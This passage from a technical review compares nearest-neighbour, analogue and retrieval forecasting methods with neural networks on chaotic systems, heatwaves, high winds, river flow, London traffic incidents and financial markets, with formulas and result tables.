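Zhang and Gilpin explain the effect of context length with a short geometric argument. A chaotic system settles onto a set of states that it keeps revisiting, its attractor. The dimension d of the attractor describes how the number of past states near a given state grows with the size of the neighbourhood. It need not be a whole number, and it can be smaller than the number of variables. The formula for the radius of a neighbourhood from the previous section applies here, with k = 1 and the dimension of the attractor in place of the number of inputs. In a context of L points, the distance r to the nearest neighbour therefore shrinks roughly as

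$$r\approx L^{-1/d}$$

The error one step ahead is proportional to the distance to the match, so it falls as the context length to the power −1/d. A record 100 times as long cuts the error tenfold when d = 2, but only by a factor of 2.5 when d = 5. Zhang and Gilpin measured how quickly the error fell in each system, and the ranking of the systems by this rate had a correlation of about 0.85 with their ranking by 1/d. The argument also offers an explanation for why other researchers had earlier seen errors fall as a power of the context length when language models forecast such series.

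The formula in the previous section also includes the density of past cases near the query. If a system visits some region a hundredth as often as a typical region, the record is effectively a hundred times shorter there. With d = 2, the nearest match is ten times as far away, and the error is about ten times as large.

The averages over the 135 systems cannot show such differences. Random starting points fall mostly in states that a system visits often, so the study tests how well methods predict recurring behaviour. A test of rare events would have to score starting points in rarely visited states separately. Copying might still be more accurate there, but its error would be larger and the context would more often be too short to contain a good match, which are the conditions in which Chronos did better.

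### Newer pretrained networks

Several networks are newer than those in this comparison. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained *Panda*, a network with 21 million parameters, on about 20,000 simulated chaotic systems, which they generated by altering and combining 129 known ones. On 9,300 systems outside its training data, Panda forecast better than Chronos, TimesFM, Time-MoE and DynaMix. It also beat a version of Chronos with extra training on the same 20,000 systems, so the advantage did not come from the data alone.

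Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, compared Panda and Chronos-2, a later version of Chronos, with a nearest-neighbour rule called DynaBase. They arrived at the rule by simplifying DynaMix step by step and checking that its forecasts did not get worse. In its simplest form, it has one parameter, α:

$$\hat x_{t+1}=c_{\text{next}}+\alpha\,(x_t-c)$$

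Here $x_t$ is the present state, $c$ is the state in the context closest to it, and $c_{\text{next}}$ is the state that followed $c$. Suppose the present value is 12, and the closest past value is 10, which was followed by 13. The rule predicts 13 if α = 0, by copying the outcome, and 15 if α = 1, by adding the past change of +3 to the present value. The forecast then becomes the present state, and the same step is repeated with its closest match.

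Hemmer and colleagues proved that with α = 0, which is equivalent to context parroting, every forecast ends in a repeating cycle, whereas a chaotic system never repeats itself exactly. When they chose α to reproduce long-term behaviour, the best value was usually about 1.01, which lets the forecast drift away from the stored path a little at every step.

In mid-2026, DynaBase, a nearest-neighbour rule slightly more elaborate than plain copying, still generally beat the newer pretrained networks on chaotic systems. In a test on 54 systems with contexts of 2,000 points, it generally did best when α was fitted to each system, ahead of Chronos-2, Panda and DynaMix. With α fixed at 1.006, a value estimated from other systems, it still performed about as well as models trained specially for each system.

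This rule can also predict values outside the range of its stored outcomes, because it adds a change to the present value, but those predictions are not necessarily reliable. Hemmer and colleagues forecast a system with a regular cycle, starting from a point far from any state in the context. Neither α = 0 nor α = 1 reproduced the system's true path back to the cycle. The forecast improved once they fitted α to one more short record that included such a return.

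Researchers still disagree about what pretrained networks learn. *Test-Time Forecasting* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026) calls it an open question whether these models learn general strategies for forecasting from a context. *Noise Titration* (2026) reports that Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 did badly on chaotic series, and worse when the system's parameters drifted or switched between regimes. It links these results to copying, which works when the near future resembles the recent past. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) found that Chronos-2 failed to predict a collapse caused by a changing parameter. A copying algorithm would fail in the same way if its context contained no collapse.

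### Networks trained on the same system

A pretrained network was not trained on the system it has to forecast, so beating one is different from beating a network trained on that system's past. Lim, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?*, compared their local method, FreeFM, with the second kind of network on the same 135 systems. FreeFM needs no training and stores every observed step from one state to the next. It forecasts by combining these steps, giving more weight to those that began near the present state, and adding a mathematical correction that depends on how it generates random samples.

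The researchers simulated 20 trajectories per system, at 100 points per Lyapunov time, and used the first 312 points of each to forecast the other 500. On average, FreeFM was more accurate than all seven trained models, which included a transformer, two other kinds of neural network designed for sequences, and linear regression. It was also the only method with an average valid prediction time above one Lyapunov time.

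Lim and colleagues say FreeFM works best where past states cover the relevant region well and is weaker when coverage is sparse or the dimension is high, so they do not regard it as generally superior. Rare events are difficult because past coverage of them is sparse. The result also may not extend to every trained network. In *Noise Titration*, a trained network called FERN had errors 10 to 100 times smaller than those of the pretrained models on chaotic series, and it stayed accurate when the regime switched. The paper compared FERN with pretrained networks, so it does not show how FERN would compare with a nearest-neighbour rule.

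### Adding past patterns to a simple network

A forecaster can also combine the two approaches through retrieval, which means looking up similar stored examples at prediction time and passing them to a model. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) developed one such method, RAFT, in *Retrieval Augmented Time Series Forecasting*. They argue that a network has trouble memorising rare patterns, and that retrieval lets it use them without memorising them.

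RAFT compares the latest window of values with every earlier window by their correlation ρ, and keeps the m best matches. It then averages what followed them, with weights

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\rho_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j/\tau}}$$

The sum runs over the m matches. With τ = 0.1, as in the study, a match with a correlation of 0.9 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with 0.8. RAFT does this at three time scales, using the original series and two smoothed versions. Trained linear layers then combine the results with the latest window to produce the forecast.

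Two features of this design could matter for rare events. First, correlation ignores the size of a movement, so a rise of 2 degrees and a rise of 20 degrees match perfectly if they have the same shape. Han and colleagues chose it to focus on rises and falls regardless of scale, and it gave slightly lower average errors than other measures on most of their data sets. But it could retrieve many mild events when the query is an extreme one. Second, the trained layers use the same parameters for every query, so ordinary cases largely determine how much the forecast relies on retrieved patterns, even when the query is a rare one.

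### Patterns seen once, twice or four times

To test their claim about rare patterns, Han and colleagues built artificial series of 18,000 steps from slow and fast waves and inserted patterns of 200 steps each. A pattern occurred once, twice or four times in the training data. When it appeared again in the test data, the methods received 96 steps and forecast the next 96.

In one version of the test, a fixed rule generated each value of a pattern from the previous 20 values, with some noise. In the other, the patterns were random walks, in which every step is independent of the earlier ones. The table shows the mean squared error, averaged over 120 combinations of series and pattern. RAFT used a single time scale in this test. TimesNet is a neural network without retrieval.

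| Pattern and method | Seen once | Seen twice | Seen four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule-based patterns** | | | |
| RAFT without retrieval | 0.259 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| RAFT | 0.221 | 0.206 | 0.213 |
| Reduction from retrieval | 14.7% | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| TimesNet | 0.228 | 0.197 | 0.193 |
| **Random walks** | | | |
| RAFT without retrieval | 0.269 | 0.265 | 0.189 |
| RAFT | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.159 |
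| Reduction from retrieval | 31.5% | 31.4% | 16.0% |
| TimesNet | 0.245 | 0.188 | 0.194 |

Retrieval helped most with the rarest patterns, as Han and colleagues expected. But the model without retrieval is linear, so it has little room to store unusual patterns. The comparison therefore shows that retrieval makes up for a rigid global model, much as the ten nearest neighbours did in the two-regime example.

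Retrieval does less well against TimesNet, which is more flexible. For rule-based patterns, RAFT's error was 3% lower than TimesNet's after one occurrence, but TimesNet was ahead by 5% after two occurrences and by 10% after four. A network that can learn the rule behind a pattern evidently needs only a few examples to overtake retrieval.

For random walks, RAFT had the lower error throughout, and its error was 25% lower after one occurrence. The start of such a pattern doesn't help a model predict the rest unless the model has stored that pattern. These patterns resemble the one-off examples that a learner has to memorise in Feldman's theory.

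The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. More examples should reduce error, yet between two and four occurrences, error rose slightly for TimesNet on random walks and for RAFT on rule-based patterns. The experiment's design favours retrieval, because each rare pattern returned in its original form and only the waves underneath it changed. Real floods or market crashes resemble earlier ones much less closely.

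### Results on real data

Han and colleagues also compared RAFT with nine other methods on ten public data sets. RAFT won 86% of the comparisons on average and had the lowest error on six of the data sets: electricity use, road traffic and four sets of readings from electrical transformers. It almost matched the best method on weather and came second on solar power.

RAFT did much worse on the other two datasets. For exchange rates, its squared error was 0.441, compared with 0.315 for MICN, a convolutional network. For weekly rates of flu-like illness, it was 2.10, compared with 1.48 for PatchTST, a transformer. The illness data provided only 485 training windows, so RAFT had few past cases to choose from.

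Compared with switching retrieval off, using it reduced the error of forecasts 96 steps ahead by 1% to 9% on seven data sets and increased it by 2% on exchange rates. Most of these gains are much smaller than those in the artificial tests. They also depended on the quality of the matches. On the hourly data from one of the transformers, retrieving random windows gave a slightly higher error than retrieving none. *Decouple to Reuse* (2026) describes a later method, SARAF, based on the observation that similar pasts need not lead to similar futures.

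With only a fifth of the training data, retrieval gave mixed results. It cut the error by 35% on one set of transformer readings and by 4% to 5% on two others, but raised it by 4% on the fourth. If a lack of examples were all that mattered, retrieval should have helped on all four. A shorter record makes training harder but also leaves fewer cases to retrieve.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TS-RAG*, describe a more elaborate system from the Chinese company Baidu. A trained network finds similar past sequences, and a transformer selects which parts of them to use in the forecast. The version that also models the relations between variables had the lowest average squared error on six public data sets, 0.310, and a simpler version came third. Xiao and colleagues argue that pretrained networks adapt poorly to rare patterns because they rely on what they learned during training. But their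 main results are averages over whole data sets, so they are better evidence that retrieval helps in general than that it helps with rare patterns. An earlier system, also called TS-RAG, adds retrieval to pretrained models such as Chronos-Bolt, according to *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026).

*Memory in Deep Time-Series Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) surveys how networks keep and use past information. It describes a dilemma for networks without an external store. A longer input window can bury a few important observations among many irrelevant ones, but compressing the past into a fixed-size summary forces the network to discard details before anyone knows whether they will matter. Rare signals are especially likely to be lost. For example, this winter's peak electricity demand may depend on what happened last winter, far outside a normal input window.

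An external store avoids the compression, but the network still has to find the right entry. Nguyen and colleagues note that current tests mostly measure the accuracy of the final forecast. A poor forecast of a rare event could mean that the store held no similar case, that the search missed it, or that the network did not use it. They propose separate measures of what a system retains, how well it retrieves, whether the retrieved information still applies, and how it manages its store.

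## What do tests on heatwaves, high winds, floods and traffic incidents show?

Few researchers have tested a local model against a neural network on real hazards, or on realistic simulations of them. The network forecast better in a detailed comparison on heatwaves, but nearest neighbours often did better in smaller tests on river flow and road traffic. Other studies compare ways of choosing analogues without testing a network. They provide less evidence on which kind of model is better, but more on why local models predict extremes badly and how to improve them.

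### Forecasting heatwaves

Real weather records contain few severe heatwaves. *Extreme heatwave sampling and prediction with analog Markov chain* (Miloshevich, Lucente and colleagues, 2023) therefore used weather from PlaSim, a climate model simple enough to simulate 8,000 years. It defined a heatwave as a 15-day period whose average temperature, relative to normal for the time of year, was in the top 5%. Two models estimated the probability of a heatwave in France or Scandinavia.

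One was a convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images and maps. The other was a local model called a stochastic weather generator, which joins up pieces of past weather to make possible futures:

1. Describe the present by the air-pressure pattern over the North Atlantic and Europe and by the average temperature and soil moisture in the region, using three-day averages.
2. Find the ten most similar past states and pick one at random.
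3. Move to the state that followed it three days later.
4. Find the analogues of that state, pick one, and continue until the sequence covers the 15 days.
5. Repeat many times. The forecast probability is the share of sequences that are hot enough.

The generator can give probabilities well below 10% because it chooses among ten neighbours at every step. A heatwave that starts immediately takes four steps, which makes 10,000 possible sequences. With only one choice among ten neighbours, the generator could not give any probability between 0% and 10%.

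The squared distance between the present state and a past one, marked with a prime, is

$$d^2=\frac{\alpha}{1152}\sum_{j=1}^{1152}(z_j-z_j')^2+(T-T')^2+(S-S')^2$$

Here $z_j$ describes the pressure pattern at one of 1,152 points on the map, T is the regional temperature and S is the soil moisture, all standardised. With α = 1, the whole map counts about as much as either of the other inputs. Values of α from 50 to 100 gave the best forecasts.

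The researchers scored both models on all occasions, hot or not, which avoids the forecaster's dilemma. Their score is

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{S_{\text{model}}}{S_{\text{5\%}}},\qquad S=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_n$$

where $p_n$ is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened on occasion n, and $S_{\text{5\%}}$ is the result of always forecasting 5%. A perfect forecast scores 1, and always forecasting 5% scores 0. The table gives the scores at the shortest lead time, after training on 400 simulated years.

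| Region | Convolutional network | Weather generator |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0.40 ± 0.04 | 0.30 ± 0.02 |
| Scandinavia | 0.37 ± 0.03 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |

The gap in France is like that between two hypothetical forecasters. The first correctly puts the chance of a heatwave at 40% on one day in ten and at 1.1% on the rest, and scores 0.38. The second can only separate days with a 35% chance from days with a 1.7% chance, and scores 0.29. The network was therefore noticeably, but not overwhelmingly, better at picking out dangerous days. More than about ten days ahead, the researchers could no longer distinguish the two models.

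#### With 80 years of data

Nobody has 400 years of detailed weather records, and even the ERA5 reconstruction goes back only to 1940. Miloshevich and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 80 training years. The network still did better on average, but its scores varied widely depending on which years were chosen. Its advantage is therefore uncertain with a record of realistic length, though there is no sign that the local model would do better.

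Even the short record contained a fair number of heatwaves. The forecasts covered 76 possible starting days each summer, so 80 years contain about 300 starting days in the top 5%, though many of these belong to the same hot spell. The test therefore covers rare events, but not events with only two or three precedents.

How much accuracy a network loses with fewer examples also depends on its design. Chattopadhyay, Nabizadeh and Hassanzadeh (2019), in *Analog forecasting of extreme-causing weather patterns using deep learning*, trained several models to predict whether extreme temperatures would occur in North America several days later, and in which part. Capsule networks, a variant of convolutional networks, were right about 80% of the time when given both temperature and pressure maps. They were more accurate than ordinary convolutional networks and logistic regression, and lost the least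 accuracy when the researchers shrank the training set. Although the title mentions analog forecasting, these are global models, which recognise patterns with trained parameters instead of looking up past cases. Random forests, which average many decision trees, are another alternative to networks when data are scarce. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) notes that they are quite competitive on smaller data sets.

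#### Why the generator fell behind

The network received maps of temperature and soil moisture within the region, while the generator received only the regional averages. Training could also adjust all the network's parameters to predict heatwaves, whereas the researchers tuned just two numbers for the generator, k and α.

Miloshevich and colleagues tested whether too many inputs were hurting the analogue forecasts, since close matches become scarce as inputs multiply. Compressing the 1,152 map values to a handful made the search for analogues much faster but the forecasts no better. Two numbers gave the same skill as the full map for France, and four did for Scandinavia. A more elaborate compression with a neural network didn't improve the forecasts either.

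Both compressions kept the information needed to describe the pressure maps, which is not necessarily the information that matters for heatwaves. A neighbour's map can look very similar but differ in the one feature that determines whether the heat will last. So the comparison doesn't show how much of the network's lead came from being global and how much from having learned which features matter.

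### Estimating how often extreme heat occurs

The generator did better at estimating how hot a once-in-a-thousand-years heatwave would be. An engineer or a health service may need only this estimate, not a forecast of when the next extreme heatwave will come. Miloshevich and colleagues gave the generator 80 years of data and ran it through each summer 800 times to make 64,000 artificial summers, which they compared with the long PlaSim simulation.

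In 7,200 simulated years, the most extreme 15-day heatwave in France was 7.07 °C above normal. The generator's estimate for an event that rare was 7.02 ± 0.46 °C. The ten hottest French heatwaves in the short data set were all at least about 4 °C above normal.

The generator, though a local model, can produce a heatwave hotter than any on record because it combines shorter pieces of past ones. Averaging whole past heatwaves could not do this, since an average cannot exceed the highest value in it. Suppose the record contains two heatwaves, each made up of five three-day blocks. In the first, the blocks are 8, 8, 3, 3 and 3 °C above normal, and in the second they are 3, 3, 8, 8 and 8. Their averages are 5 and 6 °C. By switching from an 8 °C block in the first to one in the second, the generator can produce a sequence that stays at 8 °C throughout, which is hotter than either. But no single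 block can be hotter than the hottest one on record. A six-day heatwave has only two blocks to recombine, and the generator's estimates were less reliable for six-day extremes.

The usual method for such estimates fits a formula from extreme value theory to the hottest period of each year. Given the same 80 years of data, it underestimated the most severe heat in France and gave a very wide range for Scandinavia. The generator also had errors there, where its 15-day heatwaves with return times of two to three thousand years were too mild.

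A model can correctly estimate how often extremes occur without predicting when they will occur, as the example of copying one random past outcome showed. Here the two goals required different measures of similarity. The generator estimated rare heat well with α = 1, but made the extremes too mild with α = 50, which gave the best forecasts for France. The simulated climate also had constant greenhouse gas levels, so its past predicted its future better than the real climate's past would predict its own.

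### High winds and the analogue ensemble

The Croatian weather service corrects a physics simulation with measurements from similar past forecasts, a method called the analogue ensemble. The method compares forecasts across several variables, and the measurements that go with the best matches form the ensemble (Odak Plenković, *Post-processing of the wind speed numerical weather prediction using analog-based method*). In *Improving the Analog Ensemble Wind Power Forecasts for Rare Events* (2018), Alessandrini, Delle Monache and colleagues credit the method to the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States and list uses in forecasting wind, solar power and electricity demand.

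A typical measure of distance is

$$D=\sum_i\frac{w_i}{\sigma_i}\sqrt{\sum_{j=-1}^{1}\left(F_{i,t+j}-A_{i,t'+j}\right)^2}$$

F is the current forecast and A is a past one. The index i runs over variables such as wind speed, wind direction and temperature. Dividing by $\sigma_i$, the usual variation of each variable, puts them on a common scale, and the weights $w_i$ reflect their importance. The inner sum covers three consecutive forecast times, so a forecast of rising wind matches past forecasts of rising wind.

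Suppose the simulation predicts 12 m/s at a station behind a hill. On the 15 most similar past occasions, the station measured 9 m/s on average, so the corrected forecast is 9 m/s. If the wind exceeded 11 m/s on three of those occasions, the forecast probability of exceeding it is 20%. These analogues are used only to correct the simulation's errors at one place, so they need to match on only a handful of inputs. A few years of past forecasts can be enough for that, whereas finding a match for the whole atmosphere would require a far longer record than any that exists.

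#### Too few stronger storms

Strong winds pose a particular problem for analogue forecasts because milder past cases always outnumber stronger ones. Suppose that forecasts are right on average and that the archive contains 1,000 forecasts above 10 m/s, with the number halving for every 2 m/s increase in that threshold. The 15 analogues closest to the current forecast then average as follows.

| Current forecast (m/s) | 14 | 24 | 28 |
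|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 15 analogues (m/s) | 14.0 | 23.3 | 24.8 |

Only about two past forecasts exceed 28 m/s, so nearly all the analogues come from weaker storms and make the ensemble's predictions too low. This bias would remain even if the measurements had no noise.

*Improving the analog ensemble wind speed forecasts for rare events* (2019) reports this underestimation in real forecasts and tests a correction. One natural correction uses the current forecast, which indicates how unusual the situation is. In the example, the analogues' forecasts average 3.2 m/s less than the current forecast of 28 m/s. If measured winds usually rise by 1 m/s for each 1 m/s in the forecast, adding 3.2 m/s to every member removes the bias. This is in effect the local straight line from the river example, and it also assumes that the trend continues.

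The correction in the 2019 paper significantly reduced the underestimation. It also improved the probability forecasts for winds above 10 m/s, as measured by the continuous ranked probability score, which covers the whole distribution of outcomes. But 10 m/s is only a fresh breeze, so the improvement is better evidence about fairly strong winds than about destructive ones.

*Evaluation of analog-based post-processing*, by Odak Plenkovic, Kozul and Vujec, found that analogues also sometimes improved forecasts of rare winds in Croatia, especially after a statistical correction that made such forecasts more frequent. The largest remaining errors were mostly in timing, because the wind dropped briefly in the middle of a storm or the storm began or ended later than forecast. Raising the wind speed in every ensemble member does not correct these errors.

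None of these wind studies compared analogues with a neural network. They show that analogues can improve on a physics-based forecast and that the analogues' bias on rare winds can largely be corrected, but a neural network could also learn to correct the same forecasts.

### Learning which similarities matter

The heatwave comparison suggested that the generator might have used the wrong measure of similarity. In *AI-Informed Model-Analogs*, Landsberg, Newman and Barnes (2025) tried to learn a better one, but still forecast from past cases.

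Their method gives every point on a world map a weight. The distance between two maps x and z with n points is

$$D_w(x,z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i^2\,(x_i-z_i)^2$$

During training, a small neural network receives pairs of maps and uses this distance to predict how much the weather in the target region will differ about a month later. If two maps differ over Australia but lead to the same summer in Iowa, the network learns to give Australia less weight. The weights must average 1, so raising one lowers others. After training, the method ranks all stored states by $D_w$ and averages the outcomes of the closest ones.

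The stored states came from 19 runs of a climate model, each covering 1850–2100, because observations alone would have provided too few. The first test was to predict monthly summer temperatures in the American Midwest from 1940 to 2024. With 50 analogues, learned weights raised skill by 51% over ordinary matching. Skill was low to begin with, so even with learned weights the error was only 6.8% smaller than that of always forecasting the normal temperature, which is not unusual for forecasts a month ahead.

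The learned analogues' advantage over ordinary analogues grew for the most extreme forecasts. The table compares the learned analogues with three physics-based forecasting systems. Each number is the reduction in absolute error relative to always forecasting the normal temperature, and the "extreme" columns cover the 15% of forecasts furthest from normal. The analogue forecasts were made one month ahead, and the other systems' forecasts were made half a month or more ahead.

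| System | All, half a month | Extreme, half a month | All, longer | Extreme, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCEP-CFSv2 | 14% | 23% | 8.5% | 19% |
| CanESM5 | below 0 | 30% | below 0 | 29% |
| GEM5.2-NEMO | below 0 | 23% | 1.5% | 0.15% |

The learned analogues scored 6.8% on all forecasts and 24% on extreme ones, so they were about as good as the established systems. The comparison is rough because the test periods also differed.

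Landsberg and colleagues selected extremes by the forecast, not by the outcome, so this test does not reward exaggeration. But skill measured this way tends to rise with the size of the forecast for any trustworthy method. Suppose a forecast is right on average and leaves an unpredictable variance of 0.9. When it predicts a departure of f from normal, it reduces the squared error by a share of

$$\frac{f^2}{f^2+0.9}$$

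That is 9% for a predicted departure of 0.3 and 53% for one of 1. Analogues matched only on the target region improved very little on their extreme forecasts. Those forecasts were evidently overconfident, while the confidence of the forecasts based on learned weights was justified. A user would know this in advance, which is valuable. However, the test does not assess extreme months for which the method forecast ordinary weather.

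Agreement among the analogues also helped indicate when they would improve forecasts most. In a third test, on forecasts of Southern California temperatures three to four weeks ahead, learned analogues improved accuracy by just over 4% overall, but by more than 9% on the quarter of occasions when they agreed most.

The benefit of learned weights varied. For winter winds high over the North Atlantic, they raised the skill score for choosing the right category by only 1% on observed data, although the skill score for their probabilities rose by 13%. *Multi-Year-to-Decadal Temperature Prediction using a Machine Learning Model-Analog Framework* (2025) applied the same idea to temperatures years ahead, with 30 analogues. Averaged over five regions, the squared-error skill was 0.256 with learned weights, 0.251 when matching the whole globe and 0.152 when matching only the target region. Using the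 entire library of simulations gave 0.337, so choosing similar cases did not improve the average forecast. It did improve the forecast distribution, since skill measured by the continuous ranked probability score was highest with learned weights, at 0.128, and lowest with the whole library, at −0.221.

These studies combine local and global models, because a network with one fixed set of weights selects which past cases to use. Those weights are trained mostly on ordinary months, and they cannot suit both extreme and normal summers if different regions matter before each. The studies also did not test a network that forecasts the outcome directly from the same simulations. The heatwave results suggest that such a network would be a strong rival.

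### River flow

*Instance-based learning compared to other data-driven methods in hydrological forecasting* (Solomatine, Māske and Śreshṭha, 2008) compares local models with neural networks on four short-term forecasting problems in two river catchments. Instance-based learning is another name for prediction from stored cases. The comparison also included M5 model trees, which divide the data into groups and fit a linear formula to each, and conceptual models, which represent a catchment as a set of simple water stores. The local methods often outperformed the neural networks.

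Rivers suit nearest-neighbour methods well. Over a few hours, a river's flow depends mainly on recent flow and rain, so a few inputs describe the situation well, and a record of many ordinary rises in flow contains close matches. These advantages shrink in a large flood, which may exceed every flow on record. The study compared forecasts of flow in general, so its result may not apply to floods.

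The 2008 result is a poor guide to how the two approaches would compare today, partly because the networks have changed. Hydrologists now often use recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next and so can keep track of snow or wet soil. They commonly train one network on many rivers. A flood without precedent on one river may then have precedents on another, as the Dubai rain did elsewhere in the hemisphere. A local model could in principle search records from the same rivers, but it would need a measure of similarity that accounts for differences in size, slope and soil.

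### Traffic incidents in London

A crash or a breakdown can change traffic within minutes. Guo, Polak and Krishnan (2010), in *Comparison of modelling approaches for short term traffic prediction*, tested nearest neighbours and two kinds of neural network in normal traffic and during incidents. They found that historical patterns were less informative about upcoming traffic during incidents. Any method that learns from the past could therefore be less reliable in these conditions, whether it stores cases or fits parameters to them.

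Nearest-neighbour methods may still lose less accuracy than other methods during rare events. In *Short-Term Traffic Prediction Under Normal and Abnormal Traffic Conditions on Urban Roads*, Guo, Krishnan and Polak (2012) used data from sensors in the road to predict traffic in central London 15 minutes ahead. In normal traffic, nearest neighbours was about as accurate as support vector regression, which fits a smooth function to the training data. During incidents, nearest neighbours was more accurate.

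Guo then extended the comparison to five methods, including a neural network and a random forest, in a doctoral thesis, *Short-term traffic prediction under normal and abnormal conditions*. The data came from a simulated road corridor in Southampton and from real roads in London and Maidstone. The thesis's framework added two steps to every method: smoothing the data before prediction, and error feedback, which uses a model's latest errors to adjust its next prediction. If the last few journeys took longer than predicted, the next prediction rises. With both steps added, nearest neighbours predicted best on urban roads in abnormal conditions.

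In one of these tests, described in the trade magazine ITS International, a broken-down vehicle blocked a lane of the A40 in London from about 17:57 to 18:40 while number-plate cameras recorded travel times. The two extra steps reduced the average percentage error of the five methods by 21.5% during the incident. In normal traffic, feedback lowered the error of the nearest-neighbour method only from 3.76% to 3.66%.

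Nearest neighbours gave the best predictions during the breakdown and followed the change in travel times most closely. The article attributes this to the method building no model in advance, which lets it pick up a changed pattern quickly. That explanation is incomplete, because neither the stored cases nor a network's parameters change during an incident. The query does change. Once recent travel times have risen, its closest matches come from earlier disruptions, and the training data included days with incidents. The network trained on those days too, but they were a small part of its data, so the result fits what the argument for local models predicts.

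It is also very little evidence, because one 43-minute blockage yields only a few predictions, and they are not independent of one another. The 2012 result is broader, but it concerns support vector regression, which is not a neural network. Smoothing and feedback improved the predictions of every method, which suggests that access to fresh information can matter a great deal whatever the model.

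Unusual traffic conditions also differ in how early a model can recognise them. *Multi-model ensemble for short-term traffic flow prediction under normal and abnormal conditions* lists accidents, bad weather, road works and holidays as causes. A holiday has a known date and comparable days in earlier years, so a model can find those days before traffic builds up. An accident becomes visible in the data only after traffic has slowed. Until then, the nearest neighbours of that day are ordinary days, as they were for a stress query without the stress indicator.

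### Data, similarity and precedents

Neural networks appear to do better relative to nearest neighbours when there is more data. The network's lead on heatwaves was clear with 400 years of data and uncertain with 80, while nearest neighbours did best on single roads and small sets of river forecasts. But these problems also had fewer relevant inputs than a heatwave, and the river and traffic comparisons used networks from before 2014, so the size of the data set may not explain all of the difference.

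The evidence on similarity is more direct because some experiments changed little besides how similarity was measured. With the same library of simulated weather, learned weights produced more trustworthy forecasts of extreme months. Compressing the pressure maps without regard to heatwaves did not improve the forecasts. A short list of similar cases is useful only if they resemble the new case in the respects that determine the outcome.

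A plain average of neighbours also needs past events at least as severe as the one being predicted. The weather generator got past this limit by joining short hot stretches into 15-day heatwaves hotter than any in its record, and a bias correction can do so by extending the trend among past wind forecasts. Both methods depend on an assumption about how the stretches or the trend continue, and if that assumption is wrong, adding more ordinary days to the archive will not correct it.

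## Does prediction from relevant past cases do better in unusual markets?

Financial crises are rare and differ from one another, so a forecaster may find very few past crises that closely match the present one. To deal with this, relevance-based prediction gives extra weight to unusual past periods. Czasonis, Kritzman and Turkington (2023), in *Relevance-Based Prediction*, present it as a more transparent and flexible alternative to machine learning. They have a commercial interest in the method, since Czasonis and Turkington work for an arm of State Street that supplies research to investors, and Kritzman runs an investment firm.

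In the main test, on stock market volatility, prediction from relevant past cases did about as well as the best of four neural networks and better than linear regression. Critics found no such gain over linear regression when predicting returns. None of these tests measured accuracy during crises separately.

### Similarity and informativeness

The method describes each past period i by a row of inputs $x_i$, such as interest rates and recent returns, and present conditions by $x_t$. It measures distances with the Mahalanobis formula, which puts all inputs on a common scale and allows for correlations between them, so that two inputs that move together do not count twice. With $\bar x$ for the average of the inputs and Ω for their covariance matrix, the definitions are

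$$\text{sim}(x_i,x_t)=-\tfrac12(x_i-x_t)\,\Omega^{-1}(x_i-x_t)'$$

$$\text{info}(x_i)=(x_i-\bar x)\,\Omega^{-1}(x_i-\bar x)'$$

$$r_{it}=\text{sim}(x_i,x_t)+\tfrac12\left[\text{info}(x_i)+\text{info}(x_t)\right]$$

The last quantity is relevance. A past period scores highly if it resembles the present and differs from the average.

Kritzman told MIT Sloan that unusual events contain more information than common ones. This idea comes from information theory, which defines the information in an observation as the negative logarithm of its probability. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, this information increases linearly with the squared distance from the average.

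But that measures how surprising the inputs were, not how much they reveal about outcomes. More surprising inputs reveal more when a single straight line relates inputs to outcomes everywhere. Suppose the line passes through zero and each outcome has a noise variance of 1. Dividing a case's outcome by its input then estimates the slope with a variance of 1 if the input is 1, but only 1/9 if the input is 3. If the relation bends or reverses, an extreme case can mislead about a milder one. The argument for unusual cases is therefore strongest where a global linear model would also work.

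### Why the nearest case may not be the most relevant

When we multiply out the squares in the definition of relevance, most of the terms cancel:

$$r_{it}=(x_i-\bar x)\,\Omega^{-1}(x_t-\bar x)'$$

This is the inner product of the past and present cases, both measured from the average case. With one standardised input, it is the past value times the present value. When the present value is 1, past cases score as follows.

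| Past case | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Relevance | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The case at 1 matches the query exactly, but the case at 3 has a relevance score three times as high. Doubling the query's distance from the average doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Predictions for a mildly turbulent market and a severely turbulent one with the same mix of symptoms therefore use the same past periods.

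To make a prediction, the method keeps the n most relevant of the N past cases and adds up all the outcomes, each multiplied by a weight:

$$w_{it}=\frac1N+\frac{\lambda^2}{n-1}\left(\delta_{it}\,r_{it}-\frac nN\,\bar r\right)$$

Here $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the cases kept and 0 for the rest, $\bar r$ is the average relevance of the cases kept, and λ² is a scaling factor that makes up for the dropped cases. Dropped cases still receive a weight, which is the same for all of them and can be negative. If the method drops nothing, λ² is 1, $\bar r$ is 0, and the prediction equals that of linear regression.

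In the river example, the two most relevant storms for a forecast of 85 mm are the 80 mm and 100 mm storms. A Gaussian kernel gave the closer one, 80 mm, nearly three quarters of the total weight. Weighting by relevance gives it 0.35, the 100 mm storm 0.54, and each light storm 0.03. The prediction is 76 cm, near the kernel's 71 cm and the global line's 72 cm.

The difference is larger for a storm of 50 mm. This is just above the average of 47 mm, so the two most relevant storms are again those of 80 and 100 mm, and the method predicts a rise of 34 cm. The most similar storm on record, at 40 mm, raised the river by 8 cm. With one input and a fixed number of cases kept, the prediction is a straight line on each side of the average. It can exceed every outcome on record, and for a storm of 110 mm it gives 106 cm.

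Relevance-based prediction is local in that it keeps the data and computes new weights for every query. But it chooses cases more by their direction from the average than by their closeness to the query. At one extreme, it becomes a global model.

### Blending many small predictions

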